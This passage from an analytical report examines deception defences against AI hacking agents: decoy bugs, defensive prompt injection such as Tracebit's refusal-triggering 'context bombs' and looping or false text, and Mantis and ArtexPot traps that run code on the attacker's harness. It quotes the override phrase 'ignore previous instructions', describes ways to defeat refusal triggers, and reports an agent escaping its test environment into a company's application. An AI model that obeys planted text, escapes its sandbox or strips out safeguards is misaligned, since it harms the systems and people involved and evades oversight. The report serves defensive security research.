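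Honey-patches also make unpatched servers harder to find. Suppose an agent tries an old exploit on 1,000 servers, 50 of which still have the bug. If the other 950 have ordinary patches, the agent sees only 50 successes. If they have honey-patches, it sees 1,000 apparent successes, sets off 950 alarms, and has to work out which successes are real. The 50 unpatched servers are still compromised, and the honey-patches help them only if somebody acts on the alarms before the attacker has sorted the results.

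Whether an agent can tell a real success from a false one therefore matters a lot. In *Experiences with Honey-Patching in Active Cyber Security Education*, Araujo, Shapouri and colleagues asked students to discover the deception and outwit it. The closest evidence on AI agents comes from Roh and colleagues, who name honey-patches as a forerunner of their own design. ARTEX sometimes mistook the secrets planted in their copy for real ones, but the study did not test a honey-patch, because no patched bug triggered the move to the copy.

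Honey-patches take considerable work to maintain. Someone has to write a deceptive version of each patch, make sure it does not break the next patch, and maintain a vulnerable copy that an intruder cannot escape from. *Software Deception Steering through Version Emulation* tries to reduce this work by treating each honey-patch as a small edit to the vendor's own patch. A defender can then choose which old bugs to imitate, based on what earlier attackers tried, and change the selection at a nightly reboot. Most organisations are probably better off installing the ordinary patch promptly, which prevents the same attack without a decoy to maintain.

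### Chaff bugs and the price of checking them

Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt (2018), in *Chaff Bugs*, proposed hiding a program's exploitable bugs among many decoys that an attacker can trigger but cannot exploit. For instance, an overflow is harmless if it can only overwrite data that the program never uses. They automatically added thousands of these decoys to real software, including the web server nginx, and showed that tools of the time rated them as exploitable. An attacker who finds a decoy may spend days trying to exploit it.

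Chaff bugs protect a program only by making attackers spend effort telling real bugs from false ones. They do not alert the defender, because attackers study the program on their own computers.

Suppose there are F false bugs and r real ones, and the attacker checks them in random order until a real one turns up. The average number of checks is

(F + r + 1) ÷ (r + 1)

With 1,000 false bugs and one real bug, the attacker needs 501 checks on average to find the real one. At $2 each, that costs about $1,000. If the program has ten real bugs, the average falls to 92 checks, or $184, because the attacker needs to find only one of them. The defence is therefore weakest in programs with many real bugs, even though they need it most.

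The defence also weakens as checking gets cheaper. At 10 cents per check, finding the real bug costs about $50. An attacker could also use a cheap model to discard the obvious fakes. If that costs 2 cents per bug, removes 95% of the fakes and keeps the real bug 90% of the time, an attacker who finds the real bug spends about $72.

The cost of checking a bug varies widely. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), an AI system called CVE-Genie reproduced 428 known vulnerabilities "at low average cost". Building a complete attack is more expensive. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per vulnerability, counting failures. At that rate, 501 checks would cost more than $17,000. Claude Opus 4.7 cost only $3.40 per vulnerability, because it often gave up early after deciding that a bug was not exploitable. But it exploited only 7 of the 898 vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.5 exploited 120.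 So for now an attacker has to choose between cheap checks and fairly reliable ones. If later models offer both, chaff bugs will lose most of their value.

Chaff bugs can also weaken the other traps. Anyone can trigger a chaff bug and possibly crash the program, so the defender will probably want to restart the program automatically. But restarts give an attacker more guesses at a memory tag or a randomised address.

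Nobody seems to have published a test of the original chaff bugs against an AI agent, but a closely related method has been tested.

### Decoy bugs against AI bug-finders

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* by measuring how an agent spends its time when it searches a program for bugs. In 300 runs with the model Qwen3.8-Flash, confirming a suspected bug took 11.1 times as long as suspecting it. In an average run, the model suspected 32 bugs, started checking 24 and finished checking about nine. The same model also classified the steps as suspecting or checking, and it counted doubtful steps as checking, so the true ratio may be lower.

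The RedHerring system tries to fill these few checks with decoys. Each decoy is code that resembles a real vulnerability from another program, but it sits behind a condition that no input can satisfy, so it never runs. This improves on chaff bugs because a decoy cannot crash the program.

The defender must be able to verify easily that the condition can never be true, while an attacker must find this hard. In one version, the code runs only if the square of some input x leaves the remainder A when divided by N. If N = 21 and A = 5, for example, the code never runs, because square numbers divided by 21 leave remainders of only 0, 1, 4, 7, 9, 15, 16 or 18. Anybody can confirm this by trying 21 cases. RedHerring uses an N of about 617 digits, the product of two secret prime numbers. The defender, who knows the primes, can quickly prove that no x works. There is no known practical way for anyone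 else to tell whether one does.

Zhang and colleagues put five decoys into each of 70 program versions from 33 open-source projects. Agents running five models had up to three hours to find inputs that crashed each version. They found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real bugs, depending on the model, than in the same programs without decoys. The agents spent roughly 30% to 50% of their effort on decoys, and the models that spent the most also had the largest drops in real bugs found. In one run, Qwen3.8-Flash identified a decoy as a possible red herring but still submitted five inputs to try to trigger it.

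Decoys still worked when the agent was warned that the code might contain them. After the warning, Qwen3.8-Flash found 37.2% fewer bugs in code with decoys than in clean code. The warning alone also made it find fewer bugs in clean code, presumably because the agent dismissed some real ones as fakes.

Both parts of the decoy mattered. The agent spent more output on harmless code behind a simple impossible condition than on either half of the decoy alone, but the harmless code protected the real bugs least, since the agent read it and saw nothing worth checking.

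The study by Zhang and colleagues is the best evidence so far that false bugs can slow an AI bug-finder, but it has large gaps. They ran each combination only once, left out the Claude and GPT models because those refused the task, and counted crashes rather than working attacks.

The mathematics may also protect less than it appears to. An attacker who recognises the condition as a problem that nobody can solve can ignore the code behind it without proving that the condition is impossible, since they could not reach that code even if a solution existed. Zhang and colleagues reply that an agent which skips every such path will also miss real bugs behind similar-looking code. That is convincing for a cryptography library, where such arithmetic is normal, but much less so for a text importer. Their own example is in a text-import function of the network tool Wireshark. The input to its condition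 comes from a 32-bit number, so a determined attacker could try all 4.3 billion values.

The decoys put little burden on the defender. Adding five prepared decoys to a program took 69 minutes on average, made the source code 13.8% larger and slowed the program by less than 1%. But they only slow the attacker down. If decoys absorb 40% of an agent's effort, the attacker can make up for this by running the agent for about five hours instead of three. The decoys would also mislead honest researchers and the defender's own AI tools, unless they worked from a copy without decoys.

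Open-source projects can't easily keep a clean copy private because their past versions are public. Anyone could compare the current code with an older version to look for suspicious additions. The agents in the study could not do this because Zhang and colleagues had removed the version history and blocked internet access.

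## Planting text that disrupts the attacking model

The decoy bugs that Zhang and colleagues hid in source code worked because agents read them and treated them as real. A defender can try the same with any text that an intruder's agent is likely to read, such as a log, a filename, a web page or a stored password. The text might contain a false statement, an instruction, or a topic that the model's developer has trained it to refuse. Any text that a defender plants to change an attacking model's behaviour counts as defensive prompt injection.

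### Why a model acts on what it reads

Most software keeps instructions separate from data. When a website looks up a customer's name in a database, it can send the query and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. A language model has no such separation and predicts each new token from all the text before it, regardless of who wrote each part.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C says he thinks developers may never completely fix prompt injection. They can train models to give priority to their instructions, mark outside text as data, or screen it for injection attempts, but he expects these measures only to make attacks rarer or less harmful.

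He advised organisations that build AI systems to limit what a confused model can do. The operator of an attack agent can't easily follow that advice, because an agent that isn't allowed to run commands or try the credentials it finds is little use in an intrusion. But his argument only suggests that some planted text will keep working on some models, and a defender can't use it to predict which text will work on the next agent that breaks in.

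### Kinds of planted text

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, sorted these defences into three strategies. "Cloak" hides valuable things from the agent, "honey" lures it into revealing itself, and "trap" halts it or wears it out. The strategies contain 15 techniques, and only one of them has to give the model an order. Most of the others just tell it something false. With one later addition from Tracebit, the main kinds are:

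- Hiding. The defender adds a line to a log saying that an update has closed all known vulnerabilities. In the researchers' tests, this made the model give up on vulnerabilities it had been considering.
- Luring. The researchers put a folder called "private_docs" on a file server, with 250 more folders nested inside it, all with similarly tempting names. In 20 trials, the attack agent PentestGPT went all the way to the bottom every time.
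- Looping. One file says that the credentials are in a second file, which says that the password is in a third, which says that the password has moved back to the first. GPT-4o noticed the loop but kept rereading the files to "double check". After three rounds it began to invent hidden files, and after eight it invented credentials.
- Triggering a refusal. A note tells a colleague that nobody may run penetration tests on this machine and asks him to report any scans. The model replied that it was not authorised to continue.
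- Misdirecting. A fake security report lists the company's real databases as decoys, so that an agent wary of traps avoids them.

Planted text can also show that a visitor is a language model, as in Reworr and Volkov's honeypot. A system called Mantis uses planted text to get an agent to run code on the attacker's own machine.

False statements can do lasting damage because some harnesses save them in their notes. PentestGPT keeps a written list of possible next steps and adds new leads without judging whether they are genuine. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave it a list with one obviously valuable task, logging in with credentials it had already verified, and then added irrelevant tasks. Once the list reached about 60 tasks, or 10,000 tokens, the agent picked the valuable task only about 20% of the time. All four models they tested had context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, so the list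 still fit.

Large amounts of text can also slow an agent down. When the researchers lured PentestGPT into listing every file it could write to, the list of more than 2,000 files stayed in its history and made each later step 60 times slower. A harness that trims the agent's history would avoid most of the slowdown.

### Tests on 11 practice machines

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues first tested their techniques one at a time. They wrote 249 pieces of text, put each into 17 places that an intruder commonly reads, and showed the planted text to three attack agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, which were strong models in 2024 but are far weaker than the models attackers can use now.

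On average, the text had its intended effect in 55% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. A false statement counted as a success as soon as it got into the agent's notes, so these figures don't measure how many attacks the text stopped. Another language model judged whether the statement had got into the notes.

The researchers then tried whole attacks on 11 practice machines that a hacking team had built with deliberate weaknesses. The only attacker they used was PentestGPT running on GPT-4o. It attacked each machine three times without planted text and three times with ten pieces of it. The researchers drew these pieces at random from their most effective combinations of text and place. PentestGPT found a way in on 19 of 33 attempts without the text and on none of 33 with it.

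That is a large effect, but the headline claim of protecting all 11 machines overstates it. On six of them, the agent failed at least one stage of the attack in all three attempts even without planted text. It never got past the first stage on the two hardest machines. The planted text can be credited with preventing a full takeover only on the other five.

PentestGPT was also fairly easy to confuse. It kept only its last five commands in its chat history, and many of its failures came from syntax errors. The researchers assumed that no human would step in if the agent got stuck, since the attacker would then lose the speed of using an agent. But a human operator stepped in throughout the ARTEX campaign with Mandarin instructions.

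The success rate generally fell when the researchers put a direct order such as "ignore previous instructions" in front of their false statements, often because the model or its provider recognised the manipulation. Much newer models also recognised the instruction that Pasquini and colleagues planted. A false statement without an order is less obviously manipulative. Orders did help with a few techniques, such as changing the agent's objective.

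### The first context bombs

In July 2026 Tracebit tested a different approach, which relies on the model's own safety measures. It stored a short text about a forbidden topic as the value of a decoy secret in AWS. When an agent reads the secret, the text enters the model's context, and the model may refuse to continue or its provider may cut it off. Tracebit called this a context bomb and later extended the name to other traps for agents.

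The model can keep refusing at later steps because the harness keeps sending it the forbidden text along with the record of earlier steps. Tracebit's chief executive, Andy Smith, told Wired that once a refusal is in the context, the models "are going to keep refusing", according to Outlook India's *Context Bombing Explained*.

Tracebit found that the topic had to suit the model. Text about sensitive biology stopped Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Text in Chinese about politically sensitive subjects worked best on Chinese models from Chinese providers. The company mostly avoided text about hacking, because an agent that has reached the decoy is evidently willing to hack.

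The study covered 152 runs with five models. Each agent started with a low-privilege key to an AWS account that contained ten attack paths, which are routes from that key to something harmful. One path let the agent rewrite a permission policy and make itself an administrator. Some runs used an account with no decoys, and the rest used an otherwise identical account with one decoy secret containing the text.

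| Model | Outcome | Clean account | With planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Full administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Full administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack path | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack path | 80% | 22% |
| All five | Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| All five | Any attack path | 91% | 15% |

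Agents became administrator and planted a lasting way back in during 1% of runs, down from 36%. Smaller attacks were harder to prevent because an agent could sometimes finish one before it reached the decoy.

These are the largest effects of any trap in this field, and they come from Tracebit, which has since added the feature to its product. If Tracebit divided its runs evenly, each model had only about 15 in each account, and 0 successes in 15 is compatible with a true success rate of about 20%. But a fall from 93% to zero is far too large to be due to chance.

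A more serious limit is how Tracebit chose the text. Strings that make a model refuse in a short conversation mostly fail in the middle of an attack, when the model has already read tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Tracebit therefore tried many strings on agents in a small simulated AWS environment, discarded most of the strings and used the best in the full test. The results show that a defender can find text that stops a known model, but they are much weaker evidence that the same text will stop a model the defender has not tried.

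### Nine more traps

In October, Tracebit (2026) tested nine other techniques on seven models. Most are meant to waste the agent's time or mislead it instead of making it refuse. One gives the agent encrypted material that takes real work to crack. Another is a slow password-recovery service that keeps the agent waiting and retrying. A third is meant to get the agent to describe its access and intentions. Agents faced each technique alone and then all nine together, usually in ten runs per model, with two hours per run.

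Agents reached an objective within five minutes in 41 of the 71 runs described earlier, which had only ordinary decoys, but in none of the 70 runs with all nine traps in place.

The traps were less effective over the full two hours. With all nine traps in place, GPT-6 Astra reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, Opus in 3 of 10 and GLM in 2 of 10. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that the traps cut attack success by up to 91%, but that figure is a maximum, and Astra still succeeded in most runs.

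Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* reports that Astra worked for nearly nine times as long with the combined traps and completed fewer than half as many objectives per run. However, the longer working time includes anything the agent did after reaching its first objective. An agent that steals a database in 20 minutes and then spends an hour on a decoy has a long running time, even though the decoy did not delay the theft.

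Townsend also reports a 23-fold rise in the cost of a successful attack. Tracebit calculates the cost per objective by dividing the total spent on the agents' models, including in failed runs, by the number of objectives the agents reached. If agents reach 90% fewer objectives, this figure rises tenfold even when each run costs the same. A 23-fold rise therefore doesn't mean that each run costs an operator 23 times as much.

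The average time to the first objective can also mislead, because it leaves out runs that never reached one. GPT-5.6 Cyber failed in six of its ten runs against one of the traps, and its average excludes all six. A trap that stopped only the slow runs could even make the average attack look faster.

### The report that labelled real targets as decoys

One of the nine traps was a fake penetration-test report that labelled the account's real targets as decoys. When it was the only trap used, Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached objectives less often than without it. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, although they could have exploited the targets.

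Defenders can exploit an attacker's caution by planting a document that reports a honeypot. An operator who tells an agent to watch out for honeypots makes it less likely to touch one, but probably also more likely to believe what the document says. The defender only has to write the document and leave it where an agent will find it.

Astra, however, reached objectives sooner with the report than without it. Tracebit does not explain why, but the report names the real targets, so an agent that disbelieves it or decides to check has a list of places to look. A defender might reduce this risk by mixing the real targets with many unimportant resources, though that would make the warning vaguer.

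The harness may matter as much as the model. Tracebit's ARTEX runs, described earlier, also had nine context bombs. In those runs Astra reached no objectives, compared with 8 of 10 in October. GLM rose from 2 of 10 to 5 of 9, though that difference could be chance. A defender who knows only which model an intruder uses therefore can't predict the traps' effect very well.

### Models without safety training

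A refusal trigger works only on a model that refuses some requests, an objection that appears in Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. As more attackers run models on their own computers, more of them will use models that don't refuse.

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and the company that hosts a model may also check its inputs and outputs. An attacker who downloads an open model and runs it privately avoids the host's checks. They can then edit the model to weaken its trained refusals, a technique called abliteration.

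Tracebit's results for the Chinese models may be especially fragile for this reason. Its political text worked on models from Chinese providers, and at least one run ended with an error message from the provider. The weights of such models are often public, so an attacker could run the same model elsewhere and perhaps avoid the check that stopped it in the test.

Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* describes a first attempt to answer the objection. In September the company tested its July strings on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model not included in the July study, and on a version whose refusals another group had reduced. The strings stopped neither model. The failure on the ordinary version is more informative because it shows that strings chosen for five models may not work on a sixth, even one with its safety training intact.

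Tracebit then planted an instruction telling the agent to halt, which stopped both versions in initial tests. So a model without refusals may still obey text that it reads. Removing refusals might even make a model more obedient in general, although Tracebit's tests cannot show whether it does.

The altered versions were also worse at hacking. They gained administrator access in 2.3% of runs (about 1 of 43), compared with 20.5% (about 8 of 39) for the original, based on 82 runs in total. They also took more than twice as long to reach their first critical action. The altered model had its own built-in instructions as well as changed weights, so Tracebit says it cannot attribute the gap to abliteration alone. An attacker who avoids refusals this way may lose some skill, but results from a single small model are weak evidence for a general rule.

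False statements, loops and fake reports avoid the objection more directly, because they depend only on the agent believing what it reads or thinking it worth checking, not on a refusal.

### Models that resist planted text

AI developers want their models to ignore instructions hidden in emails and web pages, and every improvement also helps attackers who use the same models. It would be hard to train a model to resist a criminal's hidden text in an email but remain vulnerable to a defender's hidden text in a decoy.

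This is a strong objection to planted orders, which models already recognise fairly often, but a weaker one to false statements. A model can learn to disregard an order to stop that appears in a log file, but to attack the network it still has to rely on some of what it reads there, such as log entries showing which software is running.

Refusal triggers are somewhere in between. The model or its provider reacts to the topic, regardless of who wrote the text. Developers could change this by treating dangerous text in a file differently from a dangerous request by the user. They have a commercial reason to do so, because a biologist's AI assistant should not stop working whenever it opens a sensitive paper. If they succeed, the July strings will probably stop working even if attackers do nothing.

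The attacking agent's operators can also adapt. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave PentestGPT several kinds of help, then measured how often the planted text still worked and how often the agent wrongly avoided harmless text.

| Help for the attacker | Planted text still worked | Harmless text wrongly avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | – |
| Warning with similar examples | 74% | 8% |
| Majority vote of several methods | 14% | 25% |
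| Model retrained on examples | 11% | 49% |
| Separate trained filter | 5% | 66% |
| Instructions describing the defence | 1% | 94% |

The researchers conclude that none of these methods really helps, because an agent suspicious enough to avoid the traps also avoids most real opportunities. That is convincing for the last row, where the agent rejected nearly everything, but less so for the majority vote. An agent that wrongly avoids a quarter of harmless text still sees three-quarters of the clues, and it may need only one. If a network has three weaknesses and each depends on a single clue, the agent would miss all three less than 2% of the time, assuming its mistakes are independent.

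The researchers' best reply is that the chance of success grows with the number of traps. If each trap has a 14% chance of working, an agent that reads ten has a 78% chance of falling for at least one, again assuming independence. But falling for a trap usually just puts a false statement in the agent's notes, and the attack may continue anyway. The test also favoured the attacker, because it used reworded versions of the examples the filters had trained on. All these figures are for GPT-4o, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on the strongest models of late 2026.

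Some newer evidence suggests that warning agents about deception can make them less effective. In its earlier benchmark, Tracebit found that agents did significantly less serious damage when warned that they might face deception. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that a warning about decoy bugs made an agent find fewer real bugs in clean code. An operator who warns an agent about planted text may therefore lose some of the performance the warning was meant to protect.

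The simplest countermeasure is to change the harness rather than the model. Tracebit has published its strings for anyone to use, so a harness could delete those exact strings before the model sees them. David C's warning to companies applies to attackers here too, because there are endless ways to reword a text to get past a list of banned phrases. But a harness could also detect that the model has refused, remove the last thing the model read and try again with a fresh context, all without recognising the text in advance. A programmer could probably make this change very quickly, and it would undo much of the advantage of a refusal that persists.

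### The defender's own agents

A company's own AI agents may also read the planted text. If one stops in the middle of a repair because it opened a secret containing that text, the defender has caused an outage.

Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects only models a company does not use. A company whose agents run on Claude could plant the political text aimed at Chinese models and leave out the biological text. But attackers also use Claude, as Tracebit points out, and the company would have no refusal trigger against those who do.

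AI tools that investigate intrusions are at particular risk, because they have good reason to open the decoy that raised the alarm. Malware authors already plant text to disrupt such tools. The security company Socket has found malware containing strings meant to make an AI tool refuse to examine it, and these strings were part of Tracebit's inspiration.

Unlike the attacker, the defender knows exactly what the planted text says and where it is, so it can have its own harness remove the text before any approved agent reads it. The defender then has to keep the removal instructions from intruders, as it would any list of decoys.

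An engineer who opens a secret and finds a paragraph about dangerous biology may well be alarmed. Tracebit reports that encoding the text in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, hides it from casual readers, while models that can easily decode it still trigger the trap about 90% of the time.

False statements are less shocking but may do more damage, because an engineer might believe them. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues therefore put theirs in places that people and programs seldom use, such as comments in a web page's code or unused settings. A fake report that calls real databases decoys needs even more care, because the security team's own staff or agents might believe it and dismiss a genuine alert about one of those databases.

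### Stopping a run and stopping an attack

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expect refusals, loops and an overload of false leads to stop an agent, and tempting distractions and pointless computation only to delay it. In Tracebit's October study, the fake report sometimes ended an attack early, while the encrypted material and the slow recovery service mostly added work for the agent.

The distinction applies to one run of one agent, though. None of this text repairs the weakness the agent was looking for, and an operator can start another copy. In the July study, GLM still became administrator in 6% of runs with the planted text. If runs were independent, an operator who launched ten copies would have a 46% chance of at least one success. Opus never succeeded, but its operator could switch to a model the text does not affect.

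Against a persistent operator, then, even a refusal mainly gives the defender time, which they have to use to cut off the access. The July results look promising for this, because every agent that completed an attack path also raised an alert. If the first copy reads the decoy after two minutes and halts, and an automatic response disables its stolen key a few seconds later, a second copy with the same key can't start.

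Delaying the agent can be enough to stop it if the defender responds fairly quickly. In the October runs, an automatic response that reliably cut off the agent within five minutes of its arrival would have prevented a success in all 70 runs with the combined traps, but would have come too late in 41 of the 71 runs with ordinary decoys. A response that took two hours would not have stopped Astra in most of its runs.

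It therefore makes sense to put the text inside something that raises an alarm, such as a decoy secret. In an ordinary web page or log, it might stop an agent without anyone learning that an intruder had a working key.

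## Traps that run code on the attacker's machine

Planted text works only if the model reacts to it, but a decoy can also attack the harness, the software around the model. An attack agent downloads files from its target, opens them, and sometimes runs programs it finds there. The harness does this on a machine that the attacker owns, rents or has hijacked, so if one of the files contains the defender's code, that code may run on the same machine.

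Criminals have long infected people's computers in the same way, with booby-trapped email attachments. An agent is in some ways an easier victim, because much of its job is to open whatever files the target provides, often with nobody watching. The defender's code might only report that somebody opened the file. It could also copy the attacker's keys or open a remote shell, which lets the defender run commands on the attacker's machine. Breaking into an attacker's machine is called hacking back.

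### Mantis

The first full account of this defence against AI agents came from Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*. Their system, Mantis, works in four steps:

1. The defender runs a decoy beside the real service, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins or a login page with an obvious flaw.
2. When an agent breaks into the decoy, Mantis adds text to the decoy's reply. Waiting for the break-in helps confirm that the visitor is hostile. The researchers also found agents easier to steer once they seemed to be making progress.
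3. The text congratulates the agent on having nearly succeeded and gives it one last step. Formatting codes hide the text from people, but the model still reads it.
4. In the active mode, the last step makes the agent run a program that gives the defender a remote shell. In the passive mode, it sends the agent into a "tarpit", a fake file system whose folders never end.

The researchers tested Mantis on three publicly available attack agents, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three practice machines that the training site HackTheBox rates "very easy". Each combination had ten runs of up to 30 rounds. Without Mantis, the agents took over the target in 60% to 100% of runs. With it, they succeeded in fewer than 3%, and Mantis achieved its aim in about 95%. The active mode worked in 148 of 150 runs with the fake file server. It worked less often with the fake login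 page, because agents sometimes made mistakes when attacking the page and moved on to the real service.

These figures are better evidence that Mantis could lure an agent than that it protected the target. In active mode, a run ended as soon as the defender got a remote shell, so the test could not show whether the agent would have gone on to find the real weakness.

Agents in the tarpit generally kept going deeper. The researchers made this more expensive by listing thousands of folders at each level, since the model had to read every name. The extra cost depended on the harness. It was much lower for an agent that truncated its history than for one that fed recent output back to the model in full.

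Mantis relied on the agent obeying planted text, but newer models and harnesses increasingly resist such text. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues describe BlackSea, a later system that instead puts infected files on a honeypot and gains control of the attacker's machine when the attacker runs them. They consider both BlackSea and Mantis's active mode "not generally applicable" because using them can count as hacking back.

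### ArtexPot

NebuSec's *ArtexPot*, which the security company released in November 2026, is a set of seven decoys aimed at the attack framework ARTEX. The company calls them "honeypots that hack the hacking agent back". None of the seven needs to give the model an order. According to the security engineer Marc David (2026), in *ARTEX Honeypots*, they fall into three classes:

- Some exploit a flaw in a tool that the agent trusts. The agent uses an ordinary program to copy material from the target, and the copying itself sets off the defender's code.
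- Others hide code in data. Certain file formats can run code when a program loads them, so an agent that only wants to inspect such a file has already triggered the trap.
- The rest offer a reward for taking a risk. The decoy promises working credentials, but the agent has to run a supplied program to use them. NebuSec reports that agents recognised the danger and ran the program anyway.

NebuSec tested the decoys on version 0.3.15 of ARTEX with its default settings, using a DeepSeek model and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had three runs against each of the first six decoys. A run counted as a success only if four test programs chosen by NebuSec all ran on ARTEX's side, so a simple message back from the agent was not enough. @IT's *ARTEX Falls in Three Minutes* (in Japanese) gives these results:

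| Test | Runs | Runs in which the method worked |
|---|---|---|
| First six decoys, DeepSeek | 18 | 18 |
| First six decoys, GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 15 |
| Seventh decoy | 8 | 8 |
| Direct prompt injection | 8 | 0 |
| Command injection | 17 | 0 |

Command injection means disguising a command as data in the hope that the software will run it. The decoys succeeded in 33 of 36 runs, or 92%, and the fastest took 27 seconds. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance. Prompt injection failed in all eight attempts, but its true success rate could still be up to about a third, so it may sometimes work on ARTEX. The test does show that the decoys worked far more often.

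The seventh decoy imitates a company's software kit for signing requests to its internal systems. NebuSec first put hidden code in the kit and got its own code to run in all four attempts. It then removed the hidden code, leaving only a deliberate weakness for the defender to exploit, and again succeeded in all four attempts. No agent noticed the intrusion during the six to ten minutes that NebuSec watched each run.

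### Why ARTEX was vulnerable

Several design faults in ARTEX made the traps more damaging. The main program, all the worker agents and every command they issued ran in one container, a packaged environment partly separated from the rest of the machine, and they ran as root, the account with full privileges. The container also held the operator's key for the language model, the password to the database of findings and the key that secured the control console, and it could connect to the internet without restriction. Code that ran in one worker could therefore reach the whole operation, though it would not automatically control the machine underneath.

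ARTEX also lacked an adequate warning system for dangerous files, and its workers could not alert each other in real time. @IT reports cases in which one worker recorded a warning about a file and another still opened it. The default setup runs three workers in parallel. As an invented example, if each worker has a 70% chance of avoiding a dangerous file, all three will avoid it only 34% of the time. With a shared warning, the first worker to spot the danger could protect the others.

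In some runs, the agents saw signs of the defender's code and reported them as a weakness in the target. An operator reading that report might think the attack was going well.

### From the laboratory to the internet

NebuSec has run ArtexPot on its own website since 15 November. On 30 November, NebuSec recorded visits that led to five confirmed remote shells, two from ARTEX and three from a framework it could not identify. In all five, the code had only an ordinary user's rights, not the full privileges it had in the laboratory. NebuSec could not confirm which action triggered the code, and had no evidence that the code reached the machine outside the agent's environment.

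Five sessions show that the method can work on agents that NebuSec did not set up. They do not establish its success rate, which would require a count of the agents that visited and left unharmed.

The 92% also comes from tests rather than real attacks. NebuSec had studied the exact version of ARTEX it was attacking, and it pointed the agent at a decoy in every run. In a company's network, the agent might find a real weakness first and never open the bait. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* cites a count of more than 130 ARTEX variants in use. Some of these may isolate their workers better or lack the tool that a particular trap exploits.

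The choice of models was more realistic. Check Point, a security company, examined ten ARTEX installations whose operators had left their databases exposed. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that models from the DeepSeek Flash family were the most common. But operators who leave their databases exposed are probably more careless than average, so skilled groups may use different models.

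### The law on striking back

Researchers own the machines that their code takes over in a laboratory, but a trap on the internet would take over somebody else's machine. NebuSec itself warns that unauthorised hacking back is illegal in many jurisdictions.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing another person's computer without authorisation. It also forbids intentionally damaging one by sending it code. The act exempts authorised law-enforcement and intelligence work but has no exemption for victims who retaliate. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allowed companies to take defensive measures on their own systems, but excluded measures that give unauthorised access to someone else's.

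Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broad too. A person commits an offence if they make a computer perform any function with intent to access programs or data, knowing the access is unauthorised. Prosecutors don't have to prove damage. Opening a remote shell on an attacker's machine seems to fit that description closely.

If a defender designs a file to take over any machine that opens it, it is a weak defence to say that they only left it on their own server and the attacker chose to open it. Somebody who leaves infected memory sticks in a car park could say the same. A better argument is that intruders have no right to complain about losing control of a machine they were using for a crime, but this is a moral argument about the intruder, and the law protects the computer's owner, who may be someone else.

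The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2017 and again in 2019, would have given companies a defence against prosecution for some kinds of hacking back if they notified the FBI first. Neither version became law.

### Whose machine the code reaches

The defender usually cannot tell who owns a machine before the trap's code runs on it. Attackers often send their commands through computers they have already broken into. If an agent opens the bait on one of those, the code runs on another victim's machine. That machine could be a hospital server, and even a test program meant to be harmless might disrupt it.

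Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers run offensive agents through other people's exposed AI services without the owners' knowledge. Zenity sells security for AI systems, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes a similar finding by Symantec, in which one agent used strangers' models and stolen keys to plan its attacks. Hijacking a model does not by itself expose its owner's computer to a trap, because the trap's code runs wherever the harness carries out the model's commands. But if a defender takes a model key from the attacker's container, the attacker may have stolen that key from somebody else, and using it would add to that person's bill.

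The visitor may also be an honest tester. While a researcher was using ARTEX for benchmark tests, an agent escaped its test environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company that provides tools for software developers. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that WorkOS described the contact as unintended and that the researcher deleted the customer data. If the application had contained a trap like ArtexPot, WorkOS would have broken into the researcher's machine. WorkOS has since begun using ARTEX to test its own systems, so such a trap could now run code on its machines.

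Such accidents may not be rare. In NebuSec's laboratory tests, agents left their assigned target in 6 of 36 runs, and some contacted real websites or cloud services. A professional tester's database may also hold passwords and details of security weaknesses from several clients, so a defender who takes over the tester's container could obtain secrets from unrelated companies.

Internet scans do not establish which users of an offensive AI tool are attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that the scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines with an exposed ARTEX console, 155 of which also ran another tool that Censys classes as a threat. The operators of the rest might be criminals, testers or people trying the software out.

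Striking back can also make the conflict worse. Chinese and North Korean state groups use ARTEX, and a company that breaks into one of their machines could provoke a more determined attack while the intruder still has access to the company's network. The break-in could also destroy evidence or alert a suspect the police are watching. An attacker who recognises the trap could pass the file to an innocent company so that the defender's code runs there.

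### Reporting home and taking control

Most of these risks disappear if the decoy only reports contact. A fake AWS key, for instance, triggers an alert through AWS's log and runs nothing on the agent's machine. The agent touched a decoy in all of Tracebit's ARTEX runs, so running code on the attacker's machine would have added little to detection in those runs.

Taking control of the attacker's machine could give the defender more information, such as which other companies the operator is attacking. It could also stop the agent, at least until the operator starts another copy. But a defender can get some of this information from what agents send to a decoy, as Amazon and *Say Shibboleth* did.

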